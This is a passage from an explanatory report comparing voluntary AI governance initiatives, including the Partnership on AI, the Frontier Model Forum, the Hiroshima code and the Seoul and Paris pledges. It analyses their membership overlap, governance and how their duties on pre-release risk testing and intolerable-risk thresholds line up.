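# Overlap and coordination among voluntary AI governance initiatives

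## What the voluntary initiatives are and how they arose

A voluntary AI governance initiative is an organisation, code, pledge or reporting scheme on artificial intelligence that no law requires anyone to join. Companies, civil society groups and governments have been starting them since 2016. *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), a survey by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, covered more than 50 active international initiatives from nearly as many bodies. A few, such as the EU's AI Act, were binding law or on the way to becoming it, but most were not.

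Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety pledges at the White House on 21 July 2023, founded an industry body with Google five days later, signed more pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026. These four undertakings may be different, or they may largely repeat one another. Anyone deciding which schemes to join, fund, merge or connect needs to be able to tell, and it helps to know first what kind of scheme each one is.

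### Four kinds of initiative

The Partnership on AI is an organisation, with members, a budget and people who keep working between announcements. Five technology companies founded it and took half the seats on its ten-member board, leaving the rest to academics and non-profits (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). It is therefore a multi-stakeholder body, meaning that its members come from several sectors. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Its members are companies, which fund it through fees and have representatives on its board (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*).

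The Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, is an intergovernmental process, meaning a negotiation among states. Through it, the G7 (a standing forum of seven large advanced economies) produced an International Code of Conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI systems. Companies decide whether to follow the code, but they do not join the process itself.

A one-off pledge is a text with a list of signatures. Examples are the 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit (the Seoul commitments). Signatories can join later, and an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more as late as February 2025. But a pledge has no staff, and it need not put anyone in charge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues,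 2025) found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the White House commitments or to inform the public about progress.

In a reporting scheme, many organisations answer the same questions, often about promises that somebody else wrote. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, which covers the Hiroshima code. Organisations fill in a questionnaire built around the code's 11 actions and publish their answers, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. So "Hiroshima" can mean a process, a code or a questionnaire, and a company that endorses the code may not have filled in the questionnaire.

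These differences limit what an outsider can do. A foundation can give money to the Partnership on AI, but not to a pledge. Two organisations can merge, but to connect two pledges, someone has to write a third document that refers to both.

### From the Partnership on AI to the Paris Call

The Partnership on AI came first, on 28 September 2016. It grew out of about a year of conversations among research scientists at Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) says that DeepMind, Google's AI unit, helped form it because it believed good algorithms would not be enough without public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion.

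Governments followed in May 2019 with the OECD AI Principles. The OECD describes these as the first international standard for trustworthy AI, and the G20 based its own principles on them the next month. On 15 June 2020, 14 countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI, carrying out a plan that Canada and France had announced in 2018 (FCC Singapore, *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*). The partnership was meant to support applied work on AI in line with the OECD's principles, and the OECD hosted its secretariat, making this an early case of a working link between two initiatives.

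Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments in the US, Europe, Britain and China stepped up their work on AI safety from that point, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, and 2023 brought a cluster of new schemes:

- The G7 opened the Hiroshima process to develop shared principles, and had published its code by the end of October.
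- On 21 July the White House announced eight commitments from seven companies, which it wanted in place while it prepared an executive order and sought legislation.
- On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, arguing that safety standards and evaluations for the most advanced models needed more work.
- On 1 and 2 November the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, to discuss the risks of those same models.

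The founders of these schemes knew about each other. The White House presented its commitments as support for the Hiroshima process, in a fact sheet that survives in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the Forum's launch statement, Anthropic (2023) and its co-founders offered to contribute to the Hiroshima process and the OECD's work, and to look for ways to collaborate with the Partnership on AI. Such offers are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that the schemes fit together in practice.

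On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korea secured the Seoul commitments from 16 companies as co-hosts of a summit intended to follow up on Bletchley. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code among their foundations. In the same year, the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was applying the Hiroshima code. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025.

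The AI Action Summit in Paris that month also showed how quickly a host can change the subject. The official programme had so little room for risk that companies' safety frameworks were discussed in hotels around the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Less than two years later, on 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting where governments and companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. He said AI now posed "real risks to our collective security", as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The signatories cited both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies,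 while the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine of each.

### What counts as a frontier model

Several of these schemes apply only to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The schemes word this definition differently, and the differences change who has to do what.

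The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. In September, as Wang and colleagues note, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model the company itself had produced, so that a trailing company's next big model was covered too. The Frontier Model Forum's original definition had a similar problem. It required a model to exceed the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, no existing model could do. For membership purposes, the Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer eight months behind the leader can qualify. The Seoul signatories settled on models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most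 advanced models.

### Why companies join and governments sponsor

Companies say they join these initiatives to earn trust. At the launch of the Partnership on AI, Amazon's representative spoke of improving customer trust. Parloff, who covered the launch, thought the aim was at least partly to defuse public concern about AI. Companies can have both motives, and a company that wants trust may also deserve it. That depends on whether it behaves differently after signing, which is hard to see from outside. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action where a company has changed nothing, and they recommend that signatories report what they did because of the promise.

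Another reason companies take part is to influence future law, though they advertise this less. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Frontier Model Forum possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum states that it does not lobby, but companies can shape the rules without lobbying. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that lawmakers now use the safety frameworks companies published after Seoul as a source and point of reference. A company that helps write best practice may therefore be drafting a future legal minimum, and it has an obvious incentive to set that minimum at a level it already meets.

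Voluntary schemes also have practical benefits, since they let companies try different methods and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. The Frontier Model Forum's founders wanted a shared library of safety tests and secure channels for exchanging information about risks, neither of which a single developer can build alone. But joint projects need everyone to take part, and Wang and colleagues point out that measures requiring coordinated action may be less likely to succeed when they are voluntary.

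Voluntary commitments appeal to governments mainly because companies can sign them quickly, while legislation takes years. The White House commitments were supposed to hold until regulation on the same issues came into force, but a temporary measure can become the lasting policy. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the measures the commitments were meant to lead to, while the commitments themselves stayed in place. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would obviously need other regulatory measures alongside them.

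Voluntary schemes also reach companies that a government cannot regulate. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments even though China did not sign the governments' declaration at the same summit. Brookings thought Beijing was probably using the signature to test reactions. But sponsors cannot force signatories to keep their commitments. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access nearly six months later.

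Governments also want information. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, hoping to spread good practice and raise public trust (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*). The weakness of this approach is that companies choose what to disclose.

Prestige probably plays a part too, though no government gives it as a reason. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the Seoul commitments a "world first". A host gets much more publicity for a new document than for persuading companies to keep an old one. If so, this would explain some of the overlap. At Seoul, Meta's Nick Clegg was already asking for the "continued streamlining of international initiatives". GPD expected in its survey that there would be some consolidation as time and money ran short, but the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima reporting framework and the Paris Call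 have all appeared since the survey was first published.

### Telling duplication from complementarity

Two initiatives duplicate each other when they call for the same act from the same organisation and work done for either does not count towards the other. They complement each other when they cover different actors or tasks, or when one uses what the other produces. The Hiroshima reporting framework complements the Hiroshima code in this last way, because the framework's questionnaire depends on the code for its content.

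The test applies to one task at a time. It involves finding the organisations that belong to both schemes, checking whether both schemes call for the same action from them, and then looking for any rule or practice by which one scheme accepts work done for the other.

Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories had already signed the White House commitments, and for them the two sets duplicate each other on eight tasks. The Seoul text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a paragraph that covers all eight White House commitments in the same order, starting with red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses). Brookings gave red-teaming and the labelling of AI-generated content as examples of what made the White House commitments more specific than Seoul's. The Seoul text includes both, though only in a clause each. Neither text has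 a provision for counting work done under the other.

This duplication creates little extra work, however, because neither pledge requires separate proof, so one round of red-teaming satisfies both. The Seoul promise of public transparency covers the numbered commitments, which do not include the repeated paragraph. Repetition creates much more work when each scheme requires its own form on its own timetable.

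The same two pledges also complement each other in content and membership. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework for staying below them. The White House commitments contain nothing like this. The UK government, one of the Seoul sponsors, expected new frameworks only from companies that had not already published one, and OpenAI had adopted its own the year before. Seven of the Seoul companies, including Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, had never signed the White House commitments, so even the repeated paragraph was a new promise for them.

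Two initiatives can look more alike than they are because they use the same words. GPD found that "safety" at the UK summit meant preventing advanced systems from escaping human control, while at the Partnership on AI it meant addressing existing harms such as discrimination and surveillance. A company that works on safety with both may be working on two separate problems.

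## Comparing who belongs and what each body is for

To tell whether two schemes duplicate each other, one must first know which organisations belong to both. Comparing membership lists is not enough, because an organisation can join by paying fees, signing a text or filling in a form, and each route gives it different rights. The Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the Hiroshima process differ on almost every point that matters to a prospective member.

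| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Hiroshima process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | US charity | US trade association | None (an agreement among G7 states) |
| Who may join | Companies, universities and non-profits, if the board approves | Companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Only the G7, though any organisation in the AI value chain may file a report |
| Who governs | Equal numbers of company and non-profit directors | Directors from the member companies | The G7 for the code, the OECD for the questionnaire |
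| Who pays | Foundations and companies | Member companies | Governments, which fund the OECD |
| Stated aim | AI that benefits as many people as possible | Safety and security of frontier AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy advanced AI |
| Main outputs | Guidance, reports and meetings | Technical guidance, research grants and warnings among members | A code and published answers about it |

### The Partnership on AI

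The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it must serve a public purpose and may do only limited lobbying. According to its page *Transparency and Governance*, its main corporate funding comes as general support, which companies cannot earmark for particular projects. This rule is meant to prevent companies from buying influence over specific research, but a company can still reduce its funding the following year.

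Any organisation may apply to become a PAI partner at any time, and the board decides whether to admit it. Companies that join make an annual contribution. The bylaws require the board to remain evenly split between companies and non-profits. The directors approve the overall strategy but not the findings of individual projects, so a company with a board seat has no formal power to block a report.

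The partners are a much more mixed group than the board. PAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists 141, including universities, broadcasters, rights groups, foundations and three UN agencies. A government body, the Korea AI Safety Institute, joined in 2025. Only about two dozen partners are businesses, so companies make up roughly a sixth of the partners but half of the board, which an Apple research director chaired in 2025. There is a case for giving companies half of the seats, since PAI hopes to change their conduct. But a small non-profit that joins will share the other half with more than a hundred other organisations.

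Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found PAI changing member companies' attitudes or getting them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought civil society's role in PAI was shrinking. The group mentioned its campaign for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance.

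A group that wants a technology banned will probably be disappointed by any forum that needs the agreement of the companies selling it, so this part of the complaint would apply to most multi-stakeholder bodies. The complaint about companies' attitudes is more serious, because a rights group's main reason to join is to influence companies. But this is one organisation's account, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-expression group Article 19 were both on the partner list five years later. PAI could answer the criticism by publishing examples of company policies that its work changed. Its annual report for 2025 deals mostly with events, new partners and publications.

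In 2025, PAI published three reports on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), started work on how AI affects human connection and trust, and set up a committee on the use of AI in large businesses. It also created a standing council of outside researchers to advise on the rigour and independence of its work.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is also a non-profit, but under section 501(c)(6), which covers trade associations. US law lets such bodies lobby freely, so the Forum's policy of not lobbying is its own choice, and its members could change it. The Forum still deals with governments. Its *Publications* page lists five responses to US government consultations between September 2024 and March 2026, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. The page lists no responses or testimony to any other government.

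The conditions for joining are demanding. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must:

- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale;
- acknowledge in public that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment;
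- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund its work for at least three years.

None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, so much depends on judgement. A company that spends very little on outside evaluations could argue that it supports them. The page also does not cover what happens to a member that meets the conditions when it joins but later stops meeting them.

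Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on 20 May 2024, one day before the Seoul commitments. The Forum has announced no new members since. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one director from each of the six members and no outside directors. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the members paid equal fees, each would have paid about $500,000 in 2025, a small sum for companies of this size.

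The Forum's mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and others share information. It concentrates on severe risks to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

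Much of the scientific work goes through the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which is several times larger than the Forum's yearly revenue. The four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with the investor Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Forum says it has allocated over $10 million in total, which presumably includes some grants outside the two rounds.

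The money has funded work that people outside the Forum can use. SecureBio, a non-profit, built a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research, and has made it available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models assist with bacterial weapons, but was withholding them until a review had determined whether publishing them would be dangerous.

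The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, managed the fund until the Forum took over, after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. One of the fund's purposes is to pay for independent evaluations of frontier models, and the Forum belongs to the companies that make those models. The change removes a layer of separation between those companies and the grants. It doesn't make the grants biased, but a foundation thinking of adding money could reasonably ask for outside people on the selection panel.

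Half of the Forum's members are also planning a new standards body, which matters to anyone weighing a three-year commitment to the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the US brokerage industry polices itself, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Supporting standards is already one of the Forum's mandates, so a company in both bodies could end up sending people to two sets of meetings on the same subject.

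### The Hiroshima process

Only the G7 states can change the Hiroshima code, so companies have no vote on its actions. Organisations have had some say over the OECD's questionnaire, since some that answer it also sat on the task force that advised on its design. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* page lists Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank among the code's supporters in the Hiroshima Partners' Community. Being listed there does not mean that an organisation has filed a report.

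The OECD does not check the reports before it publishes them. It also warns that filing one does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

The OECD received 25 reports in 2025 and, by the end of November 2026, had published 35 more from that year. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, bringing the total number of participating organisations to 44. The other nine first-year reporters, including Amazon, had not filed again, although the OECD encourages annual updates.

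The organisations that report under the HAIP framework have very little in common. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 of the first-year reports by length and size of organisation. Eighteen came from large organisations and three from tiny ones, and the reports ran from nine pages to Microsoft's 60. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has filed in both years. The questionnaire is now open to organisations that only use AI systems, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, filed a report in 2026. The number of reporters therefore gives little idea of how many developers of advanced AI the scheme has reached.

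The host of the G7 may have some influence on who takes part. No French organisation filed a report in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the presidency. Italy doesn't fit this pattern, because its presidency asked for the reporting framework but no Italian organisation filed in either year. No British organisation filed in those years either.

### How far the memberships overlap

Two measures help compare membership lists. Overlap is the number of shared members divided by the number of organisations on at least one list. Containment is the number of shared members divided by the size of the smaller list.

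All six of the Forum's members are among the 16 companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments, so the two groups together contain 16 different companies. Overlap is 6/16, or 38%, and containment is 6/6, or 100%. A convenor who has already brought together the Seoul signatories would add no new company by inviting the Forum's members.

The figure for the Paris Call is lower. The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of ten companies on 9 November 2026, and three of them, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are Forum members. The two lists name 13 different companies, so overlap is 3/13, or 23%, and containment is 3/6, or 50%. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which raises overlap to 3/12, or 25%. One name can change the result when lists are this short, so any such figure should be dated.

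The table compares the Forum's six members with each of the other lists. It counts Google, DeepMind and Google.org as one PAI partner, which reduces PAI's 141 entries to 139. It also counts Google as a Hiroshima reporter in 2026, which appears to be correct.

| List compared with the Forum | Names on the list | Shared with the Forum | Overlap | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, original signatories, May 2024 | 16 | 6 | 38% | 100% |
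| Paris Call companies, Canadian list, 9 November 2026 | 10 | 3 | 23% | 50% |
| Paris Call companies, Dutch list, 10 November 2026 | 9 | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| PAI partners, 2025 | 139 | 5 | 4% | 83% |
| Hiroshima reporters, 2025 | 25 | 5 | 19% | 83% |
| Hiroshima reporters, 2026 (to end of November) | 35 | 4 | 11% | 67% |

Five of the Forum's six members, all except Anthropic, belong to PAI. The overlap in the PAI row is only 4% because PAI is so large, which is why it is worth calculating both measures.

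The same few US companies take part in most of these initiatives. Microsoft and OpenAI are on every list in the table, and Google is on all but the Paris Call. Amazon filed a Hiroshima report in 2025 but not in 2026, and it did not sign the Paris Call. Meta belongs to the Forum and PAI and signed the Seoul commitments, but it has never filed a Hiroshima report and did not sign the Paris Call.

Outside this group, the lists have little in common. PAI's partners and the 2026 Hiroshima reporters together include more than 170 organisations, but only Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists. Complaints about too many overlapping initiatives may therefore be fair from those three, but they don't apply to a Japanese telecoms company or a French start-up, which may well have done nothing beyond filing one Hiroshima report.

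These figures cannot show whether the work overlaps. Most Forum members are also in PAI, but in 2025 the Forum wrote about biological risk and safety frameworks, while PAI wrote about human connection and AI in business. Duplication is more likely in their work on AI agents. PAI published its three reports on agents in 2025, and the Forum published a brief on security practices for agents in June 2026. Someone would have to read all four to know whether they repeat one another.

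Two bodies that share a member do not necessarily coordinate. Google DeepMind's Helen King joined PAI's board in 2025, while her colleague Owen Larter sat on the Forum's. Whether each body knows what the other is doing may depend on whether King and Larter share that information.

### Who is missing

Chinese developers are almost entirely absent from these initiatives. The UK government highlighted Zhipu.ai's signature at Seoul, but no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or PAI, has filed a Hiroshima report or is on either list of Paris Call signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are on none of the lists in the table. The nearest thing to a connection is Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that advises AI companies and policymakers and joined PAI in 2025. Concordia would be the obvious organisation to ask for help getting a PAI document to Chinese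 developers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments and appears on none of the other lists. It may never have applied to the Forum, or the Forum may have turned it down. Membership lists cannot settle this, and the answer matters to anyone trying to close the gap. If a company stays away by choice, somebody has to persuade it, whereas a company that fails an entry condition needs the condition to change or its own practices to improve.

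Smaller open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify. The Forum's capability condition rules most of them out, however carefully they work. The Paris Call did better at including them, with signatures from Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI. Ai2, a US non-profit that publishes its own models, belongs to PAI. Some developers may also find a place in the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group launched in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026).

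Few of these initiatives include civil society groups from outside rich countries. PAI has some, including Code for Africa, Data Privacy Brazil and India's Centre for Internet & Society, but its more than 140 partners come from only 17 countries. The Forum admits no civil society groups. Canada's published list of Paris Call supporters included four civil society groups, at least three of them based in Canada or France. The Indian company Infosys is the only organisation of any kind from a developing country among the Hiroshima reporters of both years.

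Governments from poorer countries are sometimes included in initiatives when their citizens' groups are not. Sierra Leone, for example, was among the Paris Call signatories on the Dutch list. Before India's AI summit in February 2026, PAI's *Four Facets of Responsible Enterprise AI Governance* welcomed the presence of governments from the Global South but questioned how well decisions would represent the public when so little of civil society was taking part. PAI has an interest in saying this because it offers to bring civil society in, but the membership lists support the argument.

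### Choosing which to join

Only a handful of companies could meet the Forum's membership conditions. For them, its main attraction is access to other developers' warnings and technical staff, which neither PAI nor the Hiroshima process provides. In return, members must commit to at least three years of funding and publicly admit that their products carry serious risks. That admission is a small concession for a company that has already made it in its own safety policy.

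A Hiroshima report takes the least work for a company that mainly wants to show customers or governments how it manages AI risks. Nobody has to approve the application. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* page estimates that the work takes three to four hours, although a company that writes 60 pages, as Microsoft did, has surely spent much longer. The company gets a public document in a standard format, but not an endorsement, and it should not advertise the report as one.

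A university or rights group that wants to influence companies will probably look at PAI first. Before applying, it should ask which company practices PAI's work has changed, and whether the companies it cares about send people who can make decisions. Access Now concluded that the answers weren't good enough. A group with a less confrontational aim might be satisfied with learning early what companies are planning. Researchers who only need money don't have to join any of these bodies, since the AI Safety Fund gives grants to organisations outside the Forum.

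The benefit of joining another scheme depends on which ones an organisation already belongs to. Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call and filed a Hiroshima report in 2026. Another pledge would mostly put it alongside companies it already meets. PAI would bring it into regular contact with rights groups, broadcasters and academics, while the Forum would give it access to confidential warnings if it passed the capability test. If Cohere has staff time for only one of the two, the choice depends on whether it has a greater need for outside criticism or for information about threats.

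## Comparing what the codes and pledges ask of companies

Whether signing another code or pledge would change what a company does depends on the details of the texts, which their headings don't reliably show. Two pledges can both include red-teaming and still differ on which models the company has to test, when, and what happens after a bad result. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that are unsure which principles, frameworks and standards they should follow. Drafters can keep things simpler by copying an existing rule, but this entrenches its flaws. A new rule can fix those flaws, but it adds to the clutter.

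The usual tool for comparing two texts is a crosswalk, a table that matches each provision of one framework to the nearest provision of another.

### How to build a crosswalk

Comparing the texts starts with splitting each one into single duties, because most provisions contain several. Action 4 of the Hiroshima code, for example, covers sharing safety information with other developers, joining a body that develops common standards, keeping documentation, and reporting to the public and the authorities. If the whole action is marked as matched because another pledge also covers information sharing, the comparison misses the other duties.

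The next step is to find the nearest duty in the other text, looking in introductions and definitions as well as numbered paragraphs. Some duties will have no counterpart, and a blank cell is more useful than a forced match. For each pair that does match, the crosswalk should then record:

- who has to act, and for which models;
- when they have to act;
- how specific the duty is, including qualifiers such as "where appropriate";
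- what proof the company has to give, and to whom.

It should also show the direction of the match, because work done for a strict text will often satisfy a looser one, but rarely the other way round.

Every crosswalk needs a date because the texts it compares can change, as the White House commitments did. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, according to the White House announcement *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text for that round, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight headings as the July version, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). But besides the new rule on which models count, the September text adds a qualifier. Signatories have to give significant attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".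 The developer of an image generator could reasonably skip the weapons tests under the September text, but not under July's. A crosswalk that matched only the headings would show the two versions as identical.

### The Hiroshima code's 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers more subjects than either the White House or the Seoul commitments, so it is a convenient starting list. In the table, Arabic numerals refer to the White House commitments and Roman numerals to the Seoul ones. "Paragraph" means the unnumbered Seoul paragraph that repeats the White House headings.

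| Group | Hiroshima action | White House | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | 1. Evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life | 1 | I, III, paragraph |
| | 2. Deal with weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release | 4 (weaknesses only) | Paragraph (weaknesses only) |
| Openness | 3. Publish capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 6 | Paragraph |
| | 4. Share information and report incidents | 2 (no incident reports) | VII, paragraph (no incident reports) |
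| | 5. Adopt and publish risk management policies | None | VI, VII and the safety framework |
| Security and labelling | 6. Protect models, servers and data | 3 (unreleased models only) | III, paragraph (unreleased models only) |
| | 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5 (audio and visual only) | Paragraph (audio and visual only) |
| Research and public benefit | 8. Prioritise research on risks | 7 | V, paragraph |
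| | 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8 | Paragraph |
| Standards and data | 10. Help develop and use international standards | Partly, in 2 and 5 | V |
| | 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Partly, in 7 (privacy and bias) | None |

Each of the eight White House commitments has a counterpart in the G7 code, and the G7 clearly worked from the earlier text. Both documents include the remark that a model's cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Both also call for a programme against insider threats that matches the protection of a company's "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Inflection AI, an original White House signatory, praised the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for building on the July commitments and making them operate outside the US.

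The same duty can be much weaker in one text than in another. White House signatories "commit to establishing" bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws in their systems, or to adding AI to their existing bounty programmes. Seoul signatories promise to give outsiders an incentive to find flaws, but don't specify one. Under the Hiroshima code, organisations are "encouraged to consider" such schemes. A table showing only that all three texts cover bounties would hide these differences, and a company that had only considered a bounty could then claim to meet the White House standard.

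In other areas the code is broader. Its labelling action covers AI-generated text as well as sound and images, although only where this is technically feasible. Only the code covers copyright, and the G7 only encouraged "appropriate safeguards". The Seoul commitments include nothing on the subject.

### One duty in full: risk evaluation before release

All three texts cover testing a model for dangers before the public can use it.

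| | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Seven US companies | Any organisation developing the most advanced AI systems | 16 companies at first |
| Which models | More powerful than any then released | "Most advanced AI systems", with no definition | Those that match or exceed the most advanced |
| When | For all major public releases | At several checkpoints, particularly before deployment | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
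| How | Internal and external red-teaming | A mix of internal and independent external tests | A risk assessment that takes account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", plus red-teaming |
| Dangers listed | Five groups | Seven groups | None |
| After a bad result | No rule | Reduce the risk | Hold the model back if the risk stays above a threshold |
| Proof | A public report on each significant release | A public report on each significant release, and technical documentation | A published safety framework and public updates |

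The White House commitment on red-teaming doesn't specify that testing must happen before release. The introduction to the July document describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, but the September document has no such introduction. Its signatories would have to infer the timing from another commitment, under which they report tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". Nobody is likely to read this as permission to test afterwards, but a crosswalk should record the omission.

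The G7 adopted the White House's five categories of risk (weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal harms such as bias) and expanded them to include nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure and models that train other models. It added two more categories, threats to democracy and human rights and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The Seoul red-teaming promise is narrower because it covers only "severe and novel threats". A company that tested thoroughly for biological weapons risks but ignored bias could keep the Seoul promise but break its White House one.

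One testing programme could satisfy all three texts if it covered the seven Hiroshima groups, involved outside experts, ran both during training and before release, and compared the results with a threshold. Most of the additional work comes from the threshold and from publication, since a report on one model and a company-wide safety framework are separate documents.

None of the three gives much assurance that the outside testing will be independent. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that the White House commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Seoul signatories have to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in assessing risks, so a company could comply by stating that it involves none.

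### Thresholds for intolerable risk

The largest addition in the Seoul commitments is a set of duties about when to stop. According to the full text in AGORA, each company must define the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it chose that threshold, give examples, monitor how close its models are to it, and describe what it will do if a model reaches it. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

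Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how one company does this. Microsoft tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with disruptive cyberattacks; and the ability to complete expert-level tasks without supervision. It may deploy a model that poses low or medium risk on these, with appropriate safeguards. If the risk is rated high or critical, Microsoft reviews the model further and adds safeguards, and it says it will pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk sufficiently. Microsoft described this process in its answer to the first question of the Hiroshima questionnaire, so it used work that the Seoul commitments require when reporting under a different scheme.

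The weakness of the Seoul approach is that companies set their own thresholds. The text encourages them to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but two companies could still keep the same promise while one releases a model that the other would have held back. Shared thresholds would fix this, and 27 countries agreed at the same summit to work on them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

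The Hiroshima code is closer to Seoul on this point than its 11 numbered actions suggest, because its introduction rules out developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". But the G7 gave no method for deciding when a risk is substantial, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had violated this provision.

### The Partnership on AI's 2024 comparison

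The Partnership on AI carried out a larger exercise of this kind in 2024, limited to documentation. Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, compared eight frameworks:

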